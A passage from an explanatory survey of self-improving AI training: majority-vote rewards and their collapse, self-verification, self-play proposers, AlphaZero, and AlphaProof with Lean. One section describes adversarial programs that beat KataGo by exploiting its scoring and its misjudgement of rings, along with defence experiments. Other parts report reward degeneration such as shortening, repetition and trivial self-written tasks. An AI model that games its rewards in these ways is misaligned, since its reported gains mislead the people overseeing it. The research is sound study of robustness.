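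He and colleagues showed mathematically that all these rewards lead to sharpening. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from a reference model. If the reward stays fixed, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is

new probability = old probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under majority voting, the reward is 1 for solutions that end in the winning answer and 0 for the rest. The odds on the winning answer, meaning its probability divided by that of all other answers combined, therefore increase by a factor of e^(1/β).

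If that factor is 2, an answer with a probability of 60% has odds of 1.5, which become 3, then 6, then 12 if the calculation is repeated from each new model. Its probability rises to 75%, then 86%, then 92%, approaching 100%. Real training moves only part of the way at each step. The calculation doesn't use the true answer, so a wrong answer that wins the vote gains probability in the same way.

The proof of convergence assumes that the winning answer stays the same and that every update makes it more probable. To test this in real training, He and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

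On the full DAPO set, accuracy rose and then fell with all five rewards, but they failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution made answers shorter, because every extra token lowers that probability. Two rewards based on average certainty led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. With voting, accuracy declined more gradually. Careful tuning delayed the collapse, but even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps.

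With 600 training steps in every run, training sets of 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse, while sets of 512 or more did. This makes the method better suited to test-time training, in which a model trains on the unlabelled problems it is about to answer. On 40 problems from a 2023 US competition, accuracy rose and then stayed level. Shafayat and colleagues also found stable gains from test-time training, but the gains were modest compared with taking a vote among the untrained model's answers.

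He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was nearly always wrong and trained it on those answers. Its accuracy on other competition problems still rose, which correct pseudo-labels cannot explain. The model was a base model, meaning one without later training to follow instructions, and the researchers cite work that attributes such early gains to learning the expected answer format. A base model's score may therefore double without a comparable gain in mathematical skill.

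Average accuracy can also rise while models get worse on some problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems through majority-vote training with three models. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems and kept solving them. Only 0.7% of the problems went from unsolved to solved, while performance worsened on 21.6%. Average accuracy still rose because the models became more consistent on problems they could already solve.

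The damage was concentrated in weaker models. On 500 problems from MATH, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse on 53.8% of them, compared with 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. On the problems the Llama model ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the correct answer received about 58% of the votes at the start of training and almost none by the final third.

Lin and colleagues found that the answers that win the vote change often early in training and then settle, shortly before accuracy drops. They used this pattern as a warning sign that doesn't require known correct answers. Their modified method gives less weight to unstable votes, gives a small reward to common minority answers, and often skips problems where a contested vote has settled. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 24.1% with ordinary voting to 29.2% for Llama, and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. The method preserves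 correct answers that the model already produces fairly often, but it cannot identify which minority answers are correct.

### How errors spread from one problem to another

Sharpening explains why a model becomes surer of a wrong answer to one problem, but not why it eventually gives the same answer to every problem, or why this happens only with large training sets. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, traces both effects to the parameters the problems share.

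In Ding's simplified model, there are N problems, each with two possible answers, plus and minus. The preference on problem i is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where a positive value favours plus and a negative value favours minus. The parameter uᵢ affects only problem i, while v affects all of them, with a strength set by λ. In a language model, v might stand for a tendency to give short answers or to favour a particular number.

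Each training step uses a few problems from the whole set. A problem's own parameter changes only when that problem comes up, so it changes more slowly as N grows. The shared parameter changes at every step. If v comes to favour plus slightly by chance, a few more votes go to plus, training rewards those votes, and v moves further in the same direction.

This growth stops once the model has made up its mind about the individual problems. With three samples per vote, an undecided problem amplifies the shared push until the probability of its preferred answer passes about 79%. Beyond that point, it dampens the push. A larger training set keeps problems undecided for longer, which gives the shared error more time to grow. The number of problems at which collapse begins is roughly

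critical N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² G)

where δ is the size of the initial chance error, and G is smaller when the model starts out more confident. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to about a quarter. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and initial preferences of about 62%, collapse set in at around 536 problems. That number depends on the chosen λ, so its closeness to the 512 in He and colleagues' experiment is a coincidence. The theory does explain why Shafayat and colleagues could delay collapse by using problems on which the votes already agreed.

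Ding also tested the theory on a small neural network that compared the sum of three digits with the sum of three others. The network never collapsed when its design prevented any parameter from pushing all answers the same way. Adding such a parameter back made it collapse again, and a stronger one caused collapse more often. This is good evidence that such a parameter causes collapse in that network, but the network is far simpler than a language model.

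Predicting which networks would collapse was harder. Predictions based on the network before it was trained by voting were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, partly because the links between problems changed during training. Ding also tried a bonus for balancing plus and minus answers across problems. It stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because another shared pattern, unrelated to the task, came to determine the answers. A check for identical answers would therefore miss some collapses.

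### Knights and knaves

A model can judge its own work in richer ways than counting votes. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measured how close such methods come to oracle supervision, using puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Rashtchian, Qi and colleagues, presenting the study under the same title, gave an example in which Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave.

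If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, but his statement would be true, which is impossible for a knave. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. Every puzzle in the study has exactly one solution, and puzzles with more people are harder. The basic experiments used puzzles with two or three people for training and two to eight for testing, which showed whether improvement on easy puzzles carried over to hard ones.

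The models were three sizes of Gemma 3, Google's family of open models. In the simplest closed loop, a model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each one several times. With a threshold of 60%, a solution counted as good if the model judged it correct at least 60% of the time, and as bad if it judged it wrong at least 60% of the time. The program discarded the rest. Direct preference optimisation then trained the model to make good solutions more probable relative to bad ones. In a second version, the model criticised and revised its solutions, and training used pairs in which it judged the original wrong and the revision right. Oracle supervision used the true solutions instead of the model's judgements.

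The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved. For the simplest loop, it uses the threshold that worked best for each model.

| Training | 1B model | 4B model | 12B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 31.0 | 47.5 |
| Closed loop, judging only | 8.4 | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Closed loop with revision | 7.8 | 42.2 | 52.8 |
| Oracle supervision | 12.5 | 46.6 | 53.6 |

The 12B model's own criticism raised its score by 5.3 points, nearly as much as the 6.1 points it gained from oracle supervision, which used the true solutions. But 6.1 points is a small gain, so the experiment left little room for a difference between the two methods to appear. The 1B model gained almost nothing from its own criticism because it was a poor judge and often revised correct solutions into wrong ones.

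Further training improved the 4B model but left a larger gap between the closed loop and oracle supervision. Three rounds of the simplest loop raised its score to 44.1%. Training in two stages, first on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five, raised it to 44.8%, compared with 53.3% for the same stages with oracle supervision. On test puzzles with six to eight people, two-stage training raised the score from 10.3% to 20.6% with the closed loop and to 28.2% with oracle supervision.

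The timing of the true solutions also mattered. A closed loop on the easy puzzles followed by oracle supervision on the harder ones reached 53.3%, the same as oracle supervision in both stages. With the order reversed, the best result was 48.0%. This suggests that developers can save true answers for harder problems and let the model train on easy ones without them, at least for this model and this kind of puzzle.

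Rashtchian and colleagues reported further evidence that the closed loop mainly sharpened the model, which got better at giving solutions it could already find but could solve hardly any new puzzles. After three rounds, the 4B model's accuracy on a single attempt had risen from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct had barely moved, from 78.0% to 78.8%.

The gains were smaller outside these puzzles. After training on 20,000 mathematical reasoning prompts, some without answers that a program could check, the 4B model rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on the 500-problem subset of MATH. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model was worse at judging open-ended solutions, but without true answers they could not separate this from the effect of changing the training problems.

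### Stricter ways for a model to check its work

*Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) makes a stronger case for closed loops because it improved models that already had extensive post-training. Lee and Liang gave Qwen3 models questions in mathematics, science and coding without any solutions. A model wrote eight solutions to each question and put each through three checks. In the first, it reconstructed the question from the solution alone and compared the result with the real question, which can catch a solution that answers a different problem. In the other two, it looked for errors of fact or logic and judged whether the answer was correct.

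The model repeated each check five times, accepted only solutions that passed every time, and then trained on them. The results below are accuracies on two mathematics competitions, AIME 2026 and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) of February 2025.

| Model | AIME before | AIME after | HMMT before | HMMT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9.7 | 12.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.3 | 69.3 | 39.3 | 46.0 |
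| Qwen3-8B | 62.0 | 64.7 | 42.3 | 48.7 |

The 4B model gained an average of 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in coding. With a simpler filter that checked only whether each solution was correct, it gained an average of 4.9 points in mathematics. Training on unfiltered solutions lowered its scores on the coding tests. The checks therefore helped, even though the same model performed them.

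The procedure also moved the computation for checking into training. When Lee and Liang left the 4B model unchanged and applied the checks during the test, it scored 68.0% and 45.3% on the two competitions, slightly below the trained model. This took up to 168 calls to the model per problem, compared with one after training.

People still supplied the questions and the wording of the checks. Lee and Liang also used benchmarks with known answers to decide which version of each trained model to keep, much as Shafayat and colleagues used true answers to decide when to stop. They trained in a single round, so the results don't show whether the gains would continue or whether the checks would prevent the kind of collapse seen with voting. Their main comparisons don't include a model trained on true answers, so the remaining gap to such a model is unknown.

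Checking works best when it is much easier than solving, as with the sudoku puzzles earlier. He and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a puzzle where players combine given numbers to reach a target. A model that rewarded its own solutions after checking the arithmetic did much better than one rewarded for confidence. Its rewards became less accurate after about 200 steps, then recovered. An instruction-trained model improved from above 60% to above 80% and worked with both checking prompts tried, whereas a base model of the same size worked with only one. He and colleagues class this as an external reward because arithmetic has fixed rules. But the model still did the checking, so its ability to follow those rules limited the method.

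In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) used outside information to train the checker itself. A model that can't find the flaw in a solution may find it when shown a correct solution. They had Qwen3-8B criticise flawed solutions with a reference solution in view, then trained a second copy to give the same criticism without seeing the reference. They also rewarded this copy for correctly accepting or rejecting solutions.

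A fresh attempt by Qwen3-8B solved 1.5% of the science problems it had failed in every earlier sampled attempt. Letting the model revise its work with an untrained checker raised this to 2.1%, and using the trained checker raised it to 21.0%. Training the checker with reference solutions therefore helped a great deal, and the checker could apply what it had learned to problems whose solutions it had not seen.

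Wu and Raghunathan then used the checker to train the model that wrote the solutions. They began with a model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning on true answers. During further training, the model revised its solutions in response to the checker's criticism, but its reward still depended on the true final answer. Its accuracy on a first attempt without the checker rose from 23.7% to 31.2%.

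When the model criticised itself instead, without any reference solutions, it scored 29.8%. Most of the improvement on first attempts therefore came from practising revision with true answers as the reward, and the trained checker added only 1.4 points. After 20 rounds of revision, the checker's lead grew to 3.9 points (43.3% against 39.4%). Self-criticism helped in both cases, but the reward for each revision still depended on the true answers.

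### Models that write their own problems

All the methods described so far start from problems that someone had collected. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the source of a system's problems from the source of its rewards, since a system can depend on people for either one. They add that even highly independent systems rely on people for goals, initial data, tools and environments. R-Zero and Absolute Zero both write their own problems but get their rewards in different ways.

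R-Zero's solver learns from majority votes on its own answers. Its proposer, the copy that writes the problems, earns the most reward when the solver's confidence is close to 50%, and it loses reward for repeating itself. This keeps the problems challenging, and the solver would learn nothing from a problem on which all its answers agree. But the majority answer is least reliable when the vote is close. If a problem has two possible answers and the solver gets it right half the time, the pseudo-label is no better than a coin toss. In Ding's theory, undecided problems are also the ones that amplify a shared error.

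This may help explain the early peak and later decline in the 15-round run described above. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that R-Zero's developers reported the same pattern.

Absolute Zero replaces voting with a program that runs code. The model sets itself three kinds of task: predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and writing a program that fits examples of inputs and outputs. Running the code checks whether each task is valid and each answer is right. A wrong answer therefore can't count as correct just because most of the model's attempts agree on it, even though the model receives no human-written problems or solutions.

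Rewarding answers correctly does not ensure that the problems are useful. Liu and colleagues cite a report from Absolute Zero's developers that the proposer tends to write trivial programs, such as one that returns its input unchanged. The code runner can check the answer to such a task perfectly, but the solver learns almost nothing from it.

The benefits may also be narrow. When Qi and colleagues tested a released Absolute Zero model, it solved 32.8% of the hardest MATH problems and 5.1% of the knights-and-knaves puzzles, compared with 49.7% and 18.1% for the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B. The comparison is not controlled, because Absolute Zero started from a base model and trained on code tasks, but it suggests that practice with self-written programs did not replace ordinary post-training.

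Liu and colleagues argue that self-play stalls when new problems no longer contain structure the solver can learn. They measured this structure using epiplexity, a metric from Finzi and colleagues, which is low when problems are too easy or too hard for the solver.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments on tasks like Absolute Zero's, stronger proposers produced data with higher epiplexity. Writing a program from examples produced much higher epiplexity than predicting outputs or finding inputs. Larger solvers extracted more structure up to a point and then less, which the researchers attribute to memorisation. Over repeated rounds of self-play, epiplexity fluctuated sharply instead of rising, the solver got worse, and the proposer's problems became less varied.

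They propose three conditions for lasting improvement: the proposer and verifier improve along with the solver, the system's capacity grows, and the system seeks new information from outside. Their experiments support the diagnosis better than these remedies, because no system they trained met all three conditions. They also caution that epiplexity is a new measure that few researchers have validated.

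## Go programs trained only by playing themselves

In self-play, a program learns Go by playing both sides of a game, and the rules give the correct result every time. A language model that rewards its own most common answer has no such outside check, so it can settle on a wrong one. Go programs trained by self-play are far stronger than any person, yet one of the best of them lost nearly every game to an opponent that loses to amateurs.

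Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

### How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned

The version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had learned partly from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained without human games. AlphaGo Zero's neural network started with random parameters. Given a position, the network produced a probability for each move and a value v, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

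Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation followed a line of moves until it reached a position the search had not yet examined, and the network estimated that position's value. At each step along the line, the program took the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √(total tries) / (1 + tries of this move)

Q is the average value found so far after the move, P is the network's probability for the move, and c is a constant. The second term directs the search towards moves that look promising but have been tried only a few times. The program then played one of the moves that the simulations had tried most often, which was usually much stronger than the network's own first choice.

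At the end of the game, the program counted the score under the rules and recorded a result z of +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

where p is the network's probability for each move and π is the share of simulations that tried it. (The full formula also has a small penalty on large parameters.) If the network valued a position at 0.8 and that player went on to lose, the first term is 3.24. If the player won, it is 0.04. The second term makes the network's probabilities more like the results of the search, so the next search starts from better guesses. A new network took over self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the previous best.

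*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with a separate network for each. AlphaZero allowed for draws and updated its network continually instead of waiting for a new version to win a match. The table gives the results of 100-game matches.

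| Program | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days | AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol | 100 | – | 0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network, after 40 days | AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 | 89 | – | 11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | 90 | 2 | 8 |
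| AlphaZero, Go | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days | 60 | – | 40 |

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. That network predicted the experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it at Go within 24 hours of starting to train.

### What the rules supplied

Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge of Go that people had built into AlphaGo Zero. The program had rules for which moves were legal, what position followed from each move, when a game ended and how to score it. Its network had a grid-shaped input, and its training used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game. AlphaZero didn't use rotations or reflections, because chess and shogi lack that symmetry.

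Scoring matters most because it supplies the criterion of success. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) describes the rules of Go as a verifier without noise, since the final position fully determines the result. Checking a game takes very little computation, and the rules stay the same as the program improves. Finzi and colleagues emphasise in their account of AlphaZero that the rules also let a learner with limited computing power discover consequences that nobody had written down.

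People still had to choose the scoring rule. Human players usually stop once they agree which stones cannot avoid capture, so their scoring is not well defined for a game that ends earlier. DeepMind therefore trained the program with Tromp–Taylor scoring, which can score any final position mechanically.

To save computing time, the program resigned games that it estimated were lost, so its own estimates decided those results instead of the rules. The researchers turned off resignation in 10% of games and used the results to keep mistaken resignations below 5%.

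### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu published in 2019, learns by self-play in much the same way. In July 2026 it played three games against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, who started with a two-stone advantage worth about 18 points. Shin won 2–1, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Before the match, Shin said that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game", according to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*.

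In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to defeat KataGo. It started from random parameters and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its parameters. Because the adversary would have learned little from losing every game, they started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

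The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It left a few stones scattered in KataGo's large territory. Under Tromp–Taylor scoring, that territory does not count until KataGo removes the stones, but KataGo often passed without removing them. The adversary then passed too, and KataGo lost. Without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of games this way, even though it had trained under the same rules.

The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and trained another adversary. This one led KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

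The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million simulations per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

The adversary won despite being a weak Go player. *Human games*, a page of game records from the same team, describes how a team member who was a novice at Go beat it convincingly. Another member, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, studied the adversary's games and learned to form the rings without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, including one in which the bot started with nine extra stones, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose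 to anyone.

### Why self-play missed the rings

Self-play measures a program against an opponent with the same blind spots. A player of rock-paper-scissors who always chooses rock will draw every game against an identical player. A perfect player, who chooses at random, also averages a draw in self-play. The rules score every game correctly in both cases, but the self-play results cannot tell the two players apart. What separates them is exploitability:

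exploitability = result of the best possible opponent − result under perfect play

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0, a player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1 and a player who chooses at random has an exploitability of 0. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play converge to an unexploitable strategy, but the evidence from KataGo shows that practical training can stop far short of one.

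In comments on *Go has been un-solved*, a 2023 forum post, Wu gave a likely explanation for the rings. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. A simple way to count a group's liberties is for each stone to pass a running total to the next. This works for a line or a branching group, but in a ring the total can travel round and include the same liberties again, so a group with three liberties may appear to have six or nine.

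Wu estimated that large rings at risk of capture occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000, so the shortcut almost always works. The value term in AlphaGo Zero's loss is at most 4 per position. Even if it reached 4 in every position of one game in 1,000, it would add only 0.004 to the average. Learning a more complicated way to count would therefore bring little benefit in training.

The shared misjudgement probably makes such games even rarer. Both players use the same network, so if it rates a ring as safe, neither has a reason to attack one or to avoid building one. If a ring does appear, both may play elsewhere and leave the mistake unpunished. AlphaGo Zero's training added random noise to the first move considered in each search, but capturing a ring takes a long series of purposeful moves.

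Wu was more than 70% confident in this general explanation. In the positions Wu examined, breaking the ring usually corrected KataGo's estimate, even when the rest of the fight stayed the same. Three other programs trained by self-play, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, also misjudged the rings, though their rules were as exact as KataGo's. Exact rules correct the mistakes that appear in training games, but they don't ensure that those games include every important exception.

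### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions that contained rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, except when KataGo used almost no search. But after further training against the updated KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move, using a slightly different ring.

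Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. For one, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds, with 18% of the defender's games played against the latest attacker. For the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can pass information directly between distant points on the board. They trained new attackers against each defence.

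| Defence | Attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Prepared positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Prepared positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
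| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In a new attack called the gift attack, KataGo gave up two stones in a situation where it would need to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position made the recapture illegal. The program misjudged the consequences of this rule even though its network's input marked the moves the rule forbids.

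The repeated training did help. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, and the separately trained attacker rarely won once the defender searched more deeply. But each new attacker changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it. What the defender learned from one version carried over poorly to the next, even though the versions are nearly the same to a human player.

Because the vision transformer also failed, Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolution was not the cause and that self-play was a likely one. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) complicated this conclusion in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, where they trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. Starting from positions that already contained rings, the original adversary beat the purely convolutional network in 70% of games and a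 network that mixed convolution with transformer layers in 24%. A network's design therefore affects how vulnerable it is, and learning from human games does not remove the weakness, probably because rings are rare in those games too. However, the researchers did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and every defence in the table had also done better against old attackers than new ones.

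In 2026, KataGo released its own transformer networks. The Go analysis service AI Sensei reports in its announcement, *Transformers are here*, that they misread complicated fights less often. This is an improvement in ordinary play, where the earlier networks were already superhuman when the adversary beat them.

### Finding the exceptions without people

Self-play does not need people to point out its weaknesses. The program that found the rings started from random parameters and learned from games scored by the same rules. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, no player had exploited the weakness in about three years of using KataGo. Unlike the date of a village fair, whether a ring is captured follows from rules the program already has, so enough computation can in principle reveal it.

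Deeper search, the most direct way to use more computation, does reduce the losses. *Beyond the Board*, the same team's summary of the defence experiments, reports that the ring attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 16 times as many simulations. But the network's move probabilities also affect which moves the search tries. Suppose that in AlphaGo Zero's formula c is 1, one move has an average value of 0.5, and the only alternative has a probability of 2%. The search first tries the alternative after about 720 simulations, or about 63,000 if its probability is 0.2%. Even if the search reaches the right position, it can still get a wrong value from the network unless it continues as far as the capture.

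More varied opponents address the cause more directly, because they can create positions that a program would not reach against itself. Ordinary self-play isn't designed to provide this variety because, as *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) points out, it looks for the most robust strategy rather than all the ways to beat a given opponent. The nine rounds of attack and defence were a modest step towards variety, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, so they suggest that faster methods of producing many different attacks might eventually give full protection. They also suggest training methods that maintain a population of strategies, or that aim directly at an unexploitable one, as DeepNash did for the board game Stratego.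 They tested neither approach on the rings.

People also shaped the search for the weakness. Wang and colleagues chose to train a program to beat KataGo rather than to play well, and their ban on early passing led the next adversary to the rings. Software could make both choices. The rules of Go would still determine whether each new attack worked, so the main obstacle to finding more exceptions is the resources needed to search for them.

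## Proofs and software checked by a program

The rules of Go apply only to Go, but a proof checker applies equally strict rules to proofs of any mathematical statement written in its language, and software tests can grade almost any program. Both can be used to reward a model without a person reading each answer. However, a checked proof covers every case of its statement, while tests cover only the inputs their author included.

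### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. In Lean, a proof is an object that someone has to build. For example, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" is therefore a function that takes such a pair and swaps its order. Lean's core, called the kernel, checks that every piece has the right form and that the whole follows from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems.

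People usually build these objects with tactics, short commands that each carry out one step of the argument and show what remains to be proved. The kernel checks only the finished object, so the result doesn't depend on whether a mathematician, a neural network or a random number generator chose the tactics.

This guarantee depends on which axioms a proof uses. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a very short false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean appeared to accept (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Two ways of running one of Lean's text functions gave different results, which created a contradiction, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The fault was outside the kernel, and the false proof needed an extra axiom that makes Lean trust compiled code. Lean's developers fixed the fault within days. Listing the proof's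 axioms would have shown the extra one next to Lean's three standard axioms.

### How AlphaProof learned to find proofs

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that adapts AlphaZero's method to Lean. A position consists of the current assumptions and the goals still to prove, and a move is a tactic. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A tree search then tries the suggestions in Lean.

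Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof started with a lot of human work. DeepMind pretrained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then trained it on about 300,000 tactics from Mathlib, the Lean community's library of mathematics. The system also needed problems to work on, because mathematics has no single starting position. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, many of them in several ways, which gave about 80 million formal statements.

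The main stage of training repeated four steps:

1. A scheduler picks a statement and asks, at random, for a proof or a disproof.
2. The search tries tactics until Lean confirms a complete proof or disproof, or the computing budget runs out.
3. The system stores successful attempts and discards the rest.
4. Training makes the tactics that worked more probable and improves the network's estimates of the steps remaining.

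Proofs and disproofs that AlphaProof had found made up 90% of the training data at this stage, and human proofs from Mathlib made up the other 10%.

Each tactic carries a one-point penalty, which favours short proofs. If a tactic splits a goal into two parts that need 3 and 5 more tactics, the remaining penalty is 5 instead of 8, because only the longest branch counts. This rewards dividing problems into parts of similar difficulty.

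The scheduler favours statements that AlphaProof solves on some attempts but not others. R-Zero favoured similar problems, but unlike its majority votes, Lean's checks are equally reliable at every level of difficulty.

This training took about 80,000 TPU-days, where a TPU is one of Google's AI chips. Translating the problems took even more, about 100,000 TPU-days.

AlphaProof can also train further on a single hard problem. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof runs the same loop on them. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved with different amounts of computing. People had translated all of these problems into Lean.

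| Computing per problem | High-school competitions | International Mathematical Olympiad | Putnam (undergraduate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Further training, 50 TPU-days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Further training, 500 TPU-days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, taking two to three days for each. These included the hardest problem that year, which only five contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry program, AlphaProof scored 28 points out of 42, equivalent to a silver medal.

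Some of these problems, such as "find all functions that satisfy this condition", required an answer as well as a proof. Gemini generated 500 candidate answers to each, and AlphaProof tried to disprove them. For two of the problems it solved, AlphaProof eliminated 99% and 98% of the wrong answers within ten minutes of search per answer. For the hardest problem, it eliminated only 7%.

Later systems have done better. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), two of them, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition.

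### Whether the statement is the right one

Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that when n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A translator might write this in Lean as

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n > 2 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is greater than 2, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers start at 0, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would accept a one-line disproof. To express Fermat's Last Theorem, the translator has to require that a and b be greater than 0.

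That mistake is easy to notice, because nobody expects a one-line disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove can escape attention. Hubert and colleagues print the Lean version of a 2020 IMO problem about real numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 that add up to 1. The task is to prove that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) aᵃ bᵇ cᶜ dᵈ < 1

If a translator mistakenly declared a, b, c and d to be natural numbers, each would be at least 1 and their sum at least 4. No such numbers could meet the conditions, so the theorem would be true automatically. Lean would accept a short proof that never dealt with the inequality.

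Both kinds of error occur in practice. Hubert and colleagues found false statements and contradictory assumptions in miniF2F, a public benchmark of competition problems, and more mistranslations in a benchmark of Putnam problems.

Their own translation model made many more errors. Shortly before the 2024 IMO, a panel of about three Lean experts judged its translations of 50 IMO problems and 50 Putnam problems. They found that 60% of the IMO translations and 64% of the Putnam translations were correct, even though every translation had already passed automatic checks, including quick attempts to disprove it. Among the IMO problems, the model correctly translated 81% of the algebra problems but only 33% of the combinatorics problems.

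AlphaProof can still learn from mistranslated problems, because a correct proof of the wrong theorem is useful practice. But a mistranslation makes the proof useless to someone who wants a particular question answered. Experts translated the 2024 IMO problems by hand, and one combinatorics problem was so awkward to state that their attempts on the first day failed. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers then judged AlphaProof's proofs under the official rules and gave them full marks.

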